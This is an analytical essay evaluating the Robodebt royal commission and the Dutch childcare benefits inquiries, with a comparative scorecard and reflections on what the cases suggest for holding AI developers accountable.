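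Those terms are broad, but Labor was ordering an inquiry into its opponents, so a wide mandate carried little political risk. An evaluator should therefore check whether the terms spared anyone. They don't appear to have, since the report criticises public servants as well as ministers, and several watchdogs that failed to stop the scheme, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

The Robodebt Royal Commission could compel evidence and often did. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, which brought in more than 958,000 documents from the government. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The documents mattered more than the testimony. The commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the report quotes emails and briefs at length because there was so little direct evidence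 of what happened.

The documents show how the scheme got past people who knew it was probably unlawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it. The department repeated its objections in January 2015. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. That March, a Cabinet committee received a paper saying the government would not change how it assessed income.

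The commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet. It could not conclude the same about two colleagues who had worked on the misleading document. The report was right not to treat everyone involved as equally guilty.

It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the scheme reviewed people's records 220,439 times before 2017 and 928,751 times afterwards, so about 81% of the reviews came after the problems were apparent. Not every review produced a debt, but far fewer people would have been reviewed if ministers had stopped the scheme then.

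Public engagement is harder to judge. The commission received 1,099 submissions, and its livestream had 686,161 viewers. The report has separate chapters on the scheme's effects on recipients and on the staff who had to administer it. These are good signs, but the figures don't show how closely participants resembled the roughly 450,000 people affected, or whether they felt the commission had listened.

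### Fifty-six recommendations or fifty-seven

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government classed one of them as a "closing observation" and announced that it had accepted the other 56, some only in principle. The closing observation was that a section of the Freedom of Information Act that exempts Cabinet documents from release should be repealed. The government refused because it thought ministers needed to be able to argue freely in private.

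That is a respectable reason, and the commission had placed the item among its closing observations. But the choice of label made 56 acceptances out of 57 count as full acceptance. The refused item was also important, because the exemption covers papers like the one that misled Cabinet in 2015.

The recommendations vary in quality. One of the better ones deals with officials who leave unwelcome legal advice in draft. It requires the Department of Social Services to have the advice finalised within three months or record why it did not. An auditor could check compliance from the files. Thirteen of the 56 recommendations concern government lawyers, which fits the finding that legal warnings were not acted on.

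The two recommendations on automated decisions have weaker wording. The government should "consider" a consistent legal framework under the first, and "consider" a body to monitor and audit automated systems under the second. The first also includes firmer recommendations that people have a clear way to seek a review, that departments explain their systems in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the first recommendation but promised only to consider review pathways and transparency as part of possible reforms. It could therefore consult for years and still claim to be doing what it agreed to.

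Some of the measures in the response also predate the inquiry. On identifying vulnerable people, the government cited a strategy that the benefits agency had issued in July 2021, more than a year before the commission existed. But the Department of Social Services issued its guidance on finalising legal advice in November 2022, while the commission was at work. The commission may well have prompted that guidance, although the date alone can't prove this.

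There is fairly good evidence that some recommendations have been carried out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, an independent federal agency, later said that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how departments deal with the Ombudsman. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reports that a bill drafted in response to the royal commission put public servants under a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigators. These changes address two ways officials kept the scheme going.

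The government accepted a six-year limit on recovering old debts only in principle and promised to consider options. The limit would protect people who no longer have their payslips. An implementation rate weighted by the strength of each measure would probably be lower than the simple rate, because training lawyers is a weak measure, while a limit on old debts and binding rules for automation are stronger.

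### Robodebt's results by late 2026

The sealed chapter recommended that several bodies investigate named individuals. Holmes asked for it to stay secret to avoid prejudicing later court cases. It was public by April 2026, after all the investigations had finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

Six of the referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. They concerned five officials and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The commission at first declined to investigate, then reversed its decision and began work in April 2025, 21 months after receiving the referrals.

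The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of the officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary there, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they had made during its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings.

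A separate process found that two former department heads had broken the public servants' code of conduct, PS News reports. Morrison said he had relied on departmental advice that was wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. The royal commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The commission seems to have made the clearest difference to compensation. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that the 2021 settlement did not take account of what the commission later uncovered, including officials' attempts to mislead investigations into the scheme. The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in September 2024 and negotiated a new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or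 A$3,800 each on average.

Most of the money has not been paid yet. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Late registration closed in May 2026, and those who missed it will get nothing from the new settlement. The claimants make up a little over a quarter of the estimated 450,000 people affected, though some of the others may not have been eligible.

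Process tracing supports giving the commission much of the credit for the new settlement. The extra money followed new evidence of concealment, the kind that compulsory powers are good at producing. But LSJ's *Historic $475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme* reports that, according to Gordon Legal, the second class action also uncovered new evidence, so the lawyers deserve part of the credit, though nobody can say exactly how much.

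Progress on automated decision-making law has been poor. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it tasked the attorney-general with developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The framework still did not exist on 7 September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create one (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). The government was unlikely to support her bill because it was still consulting on its own version.

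Meanwhile, the government has continued to automate. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a disability support bill that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. Their view is a critic's, as Edward Santow is a former Human Rights Commissioner who advocates tighter rules. Still, a royal commission had asked for a clear path to review three years earlier, and it is hard to defend extending automation before deciding how people can challenge automated decisions.

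### What the Dutch risk model did and did not cause

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount once it knows a family's income and childcare costs. From 2013 the benefits office, part of the tax administration, used a machine-learning model to score claims for the risk of error. The model was trained on past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials manually checked the claims with the highest scores.

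One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* added that officials who checked high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores. This gave them a poor basis for an independent check.

The score affected who faced a check, but not how much they had to repay. For years the benefits office read the law as all or nothing. If a family received €12,000 in a year but could not prove it had paid the last €400 of its own share of the childcare bill, the office could demand the whole €12,000 back. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

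Officials made matters worse by refusing affordable repayment plans to parents they accused, often without good evidence, of intent or gross negligence. They also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected a childminding agency the families used. Those group investigations started with these suspicions, not with the model's scores.

Two counterfactuals help separate these causes. If the office had checked the same number of claims but picked them at random, discrimination by the model would have disappeared, but many families would still have faced ruinous demands. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the unproven part of the benefit, the checks would still have been discriminatory, but the debts would have been far smaller. The model was therefore only one cause of the affair, but it would be wrong to leave it out, because it exposed some groups to a harsh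 system more than others.

### The two Dutch parliamentary inquiries

As in Australia, much was already known before parliament's first inquiry. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents then kept up the pressure. By the end of 2019 the administrative court had changed its reading of the law, an official advisory committee had found that the office had treated parents unfairly, and the responsible junior minister had resigned. In March 2020 the government set aside €500 million for redress.

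Parliament set up its first committee in July 2020 and gave it a narrow task, mainly to find out what ministers and senior officials had known about the harsh approach and what they had done. That November, the committee questioned them, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte, in public and under oath. During the inquiry, the public learned of a 2017 memo in which the benefits office's own legal adviser warned that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents.

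The committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament for passing harsh legislation, and the administrative courts for upholding it. It asked all of them to consider how to prevent a repeat, but did not give them a detailed list of tasks.

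Five days after the report came out, the government promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and on 15 January 2021 the cabinet resigned. The timing makes the report a very likely cause of both, but it was not the only one. The leader of the Labour Party, who had been a minister in the previous government, had stepped down over the affair the day before the cabinet resigned. A general election was also only two months away, so ministers gave up less by resigning than they would have earlier. They stayed on as caretakers, and Rutte's party won the election.

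After the committee's criticism, the highest administrative court reviewed its own part in the affair and acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to its strict reading for too long. Few inquiries lead judges to do this. However, the court had already changed its rulings in 2019, so the review explained the old mistake rather than correcting it.

Parliament's second and fuller inquiry began in 2022 and reported in February 2024. It examined several decades of policy on fraud and public services, and covered other kinds of social security as well as childcare benefit. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

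The first inquiry was better for parents who needed help quickly. The second explained more, because it examined why politicians of nearly all parties had wanted such a severe approach to fraud. In both, members of parliament were judging their own institution. To their credit, they did criticise it, but an outside body would have been better placed to do so.

### Dutch redress and oversight of algorithms

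Seeking compensation became a second ordeal for many parents. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but nearly 70,000 had applied when registration closed at the start of 2024. The flat payment of €30,000 was meant to be quick and generous, but it also gave people with small or doubtful losses a strong reason to apply. Officials had to examine every claim while families with much greater losses waited for a full assessment. Parents could claim penalty payments when officials missed legal deadlines, which added to the cost. By 2022 the government expected to spend more than €5 billion, over ten times the amount it had set aside two years earlier.

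Nobody went to prison. The finance ministry reported its own tax administration to prosecutors in 2020, but in January 2021 the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state is largely immune from prosecution. At the end of 2021 the Data Protection Authority officially found wrongdoing in the tax administration's use of nationality data and fined it €2.75 million, though this meant one part of the state was paying another.

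The Netherlands acted faster than Australia on algorithms. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses, although departments did not at first have to list theirs. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority became responsible for coordinating regulators' oversight of algorithms. Both changes came before the second inquiry reported, so that inquiry cannot have caused them. The first inquiry probably helped by making the affair impossible to ignore. However, Amnesty's campaign and the authority's own findings on the model dealt much more directly with algorithms, and may have contributed more.

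### The scorecard

The table groups the fourteen adapted criteria and the later checks on evidence and reports into six parts. Its first row lists results that came too early for the inquiries to have caused them. The Australian entries extend to late 2026 and the Dutch ones to early 2024.

| Part | Robodebt royal commission (2023) | Dutch parliamentary inquiries (2020 and 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Already done, so no credit | Court ruling and end of averaging (2019); refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million settlement (2020–21) | Before 2020's: press reports, new court rulings, a minister's resignation, €500 million for redress, findings on nationality data. Before 2024's: cabinet resignation, €30,000 payments, algorithm register |
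| Mandate | Strong: compulsory powers and broad terms, though the scheme's political opponents ordered it | 2020 mixed: testimony under oath, but a narrow question. 2024 strong: decades of policy and all branches of the state |
| Evidence | Strong: 958,000 documents, which revealed how averaging disappeared from the Cabinet paper | Good on who knew what, including the 2017 memo; other bodies did the main work on the model |
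| Engagement | Fairly good: 1,099 submissions and public hearings, but no measure of whether people felt heard | 2020 mixed: parents' campaigns led to it, but the public hearings concentrated on officials and ministers. 2024 not rated |
| Report | Strong: explains the sources of its findings and separates deliberate deception from error | 2020 good: fast and clear, with blame for parliament itself. 2024 good: a fuller account of causes |
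| Recommendations | Mixed: precise on legal advice, vague on automation; 56 of 57 accepted, at least in principle | 2020 weak: a call for reflection, with no detailed tasks. 2024 too early to rate |
| Impact | Mixed: helped to win A$475 million and led to stronger oversight, but no prosecutions and no automation law | 2020 mixed: a resignation and large payments within weeks, then years of delay. 2024 too early to rate |

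Fair evaluators could disagree with several of these judgements, probably most of all with the rating of the Robodebt commission's impact. Someone who thinks accountability requires punishment would call the impact weak, because none of the six people referred to the anti-corruption agency will face prosecution as a result, while someone more concerned with what victims receive would call it strong because of the new settlement. The "mixed" rating is a compromise. It also partly reflects the missing automation law, which a third evaluator might excuse because the commission asked the government only to consider one.

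Evaluators may also disagree about whether the commission should have relied less on compulsion. Compelled answers can be useless in a criminal court, so forcing people to speak may make it harder to convict them later. But with less compulsion, the public would know much less about what happened, and prosecutors might still have failed. For a scheme that the government had already abandoned, getting the facts out was probably the better choice, though the bereaved families might disagree.

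The Dutch cabinet's resignation in January 2021 is also hard to judge. Whole governments rarely accept political responsibility for an administrative injustice, as this one did. But the same prime minister led the new cabinet that took office a year later, and the resignation did not speed up payments to parents. An evaluator who considered only whether responsible people lost their posts would have to count the resignation as a success at first, then reconsider when the new cabinet took office.

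The starting point also affects the scores. An evaluator who judged the official response to each scandal as a whole would credit it with the refunds, court rulings and reforms. The table is stricter because it counts only what each inquiry added. That is the right measure for deciding whether to hold another inquiry, but it can make a late inquiry look less useful than it was to people who had waited years for an official account.

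### What the two cases cannot show

Both systems belonged to states, and each inquiry had legal power over the people who ran them. The Australian commission could order departments to hand over emails, and Dutch members of parliament could question their prime minister under oath. The inquiries' high marks for evidence are therefore a poor guide to how well a similar inquiry could investigate a foreign company, which it might have no power to compel.

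Even a domestic supplier can be hard to investigate. Stewart describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS, a privately developed tool that scores defendants, although the defendant could not verify his own score. In another case Stewart describes, a US agency won a $365,000 settlement from a company whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The agency could prove this from the pattern of results across many applicants. Investigators could use the same approach on a foreign system if it makes the same kind of decision many times and someone in their own country holds the results. A harmful conversation with a chatbot, though, may have no close equivalent to compare it with.

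The faults were also easier to explain than those of a general-purpose model. Robodebt's came from a single averaging rule. The Dutch model was harder to understand, but it had one task and a known set of inputs, and the all-or-nothing rule that caused most of the harm came from people's interpretation of a law. A general-purpose model does thousands of different tasks and often reaches people through other companies' products. Neither country's experience shows whether an inquiry could trace a harm through such a model and the products that use it.

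Both governments could write to the people they had pursued and pay large sums from public funds, but an AI developer could run out of money before compensating everyone it had harmed.
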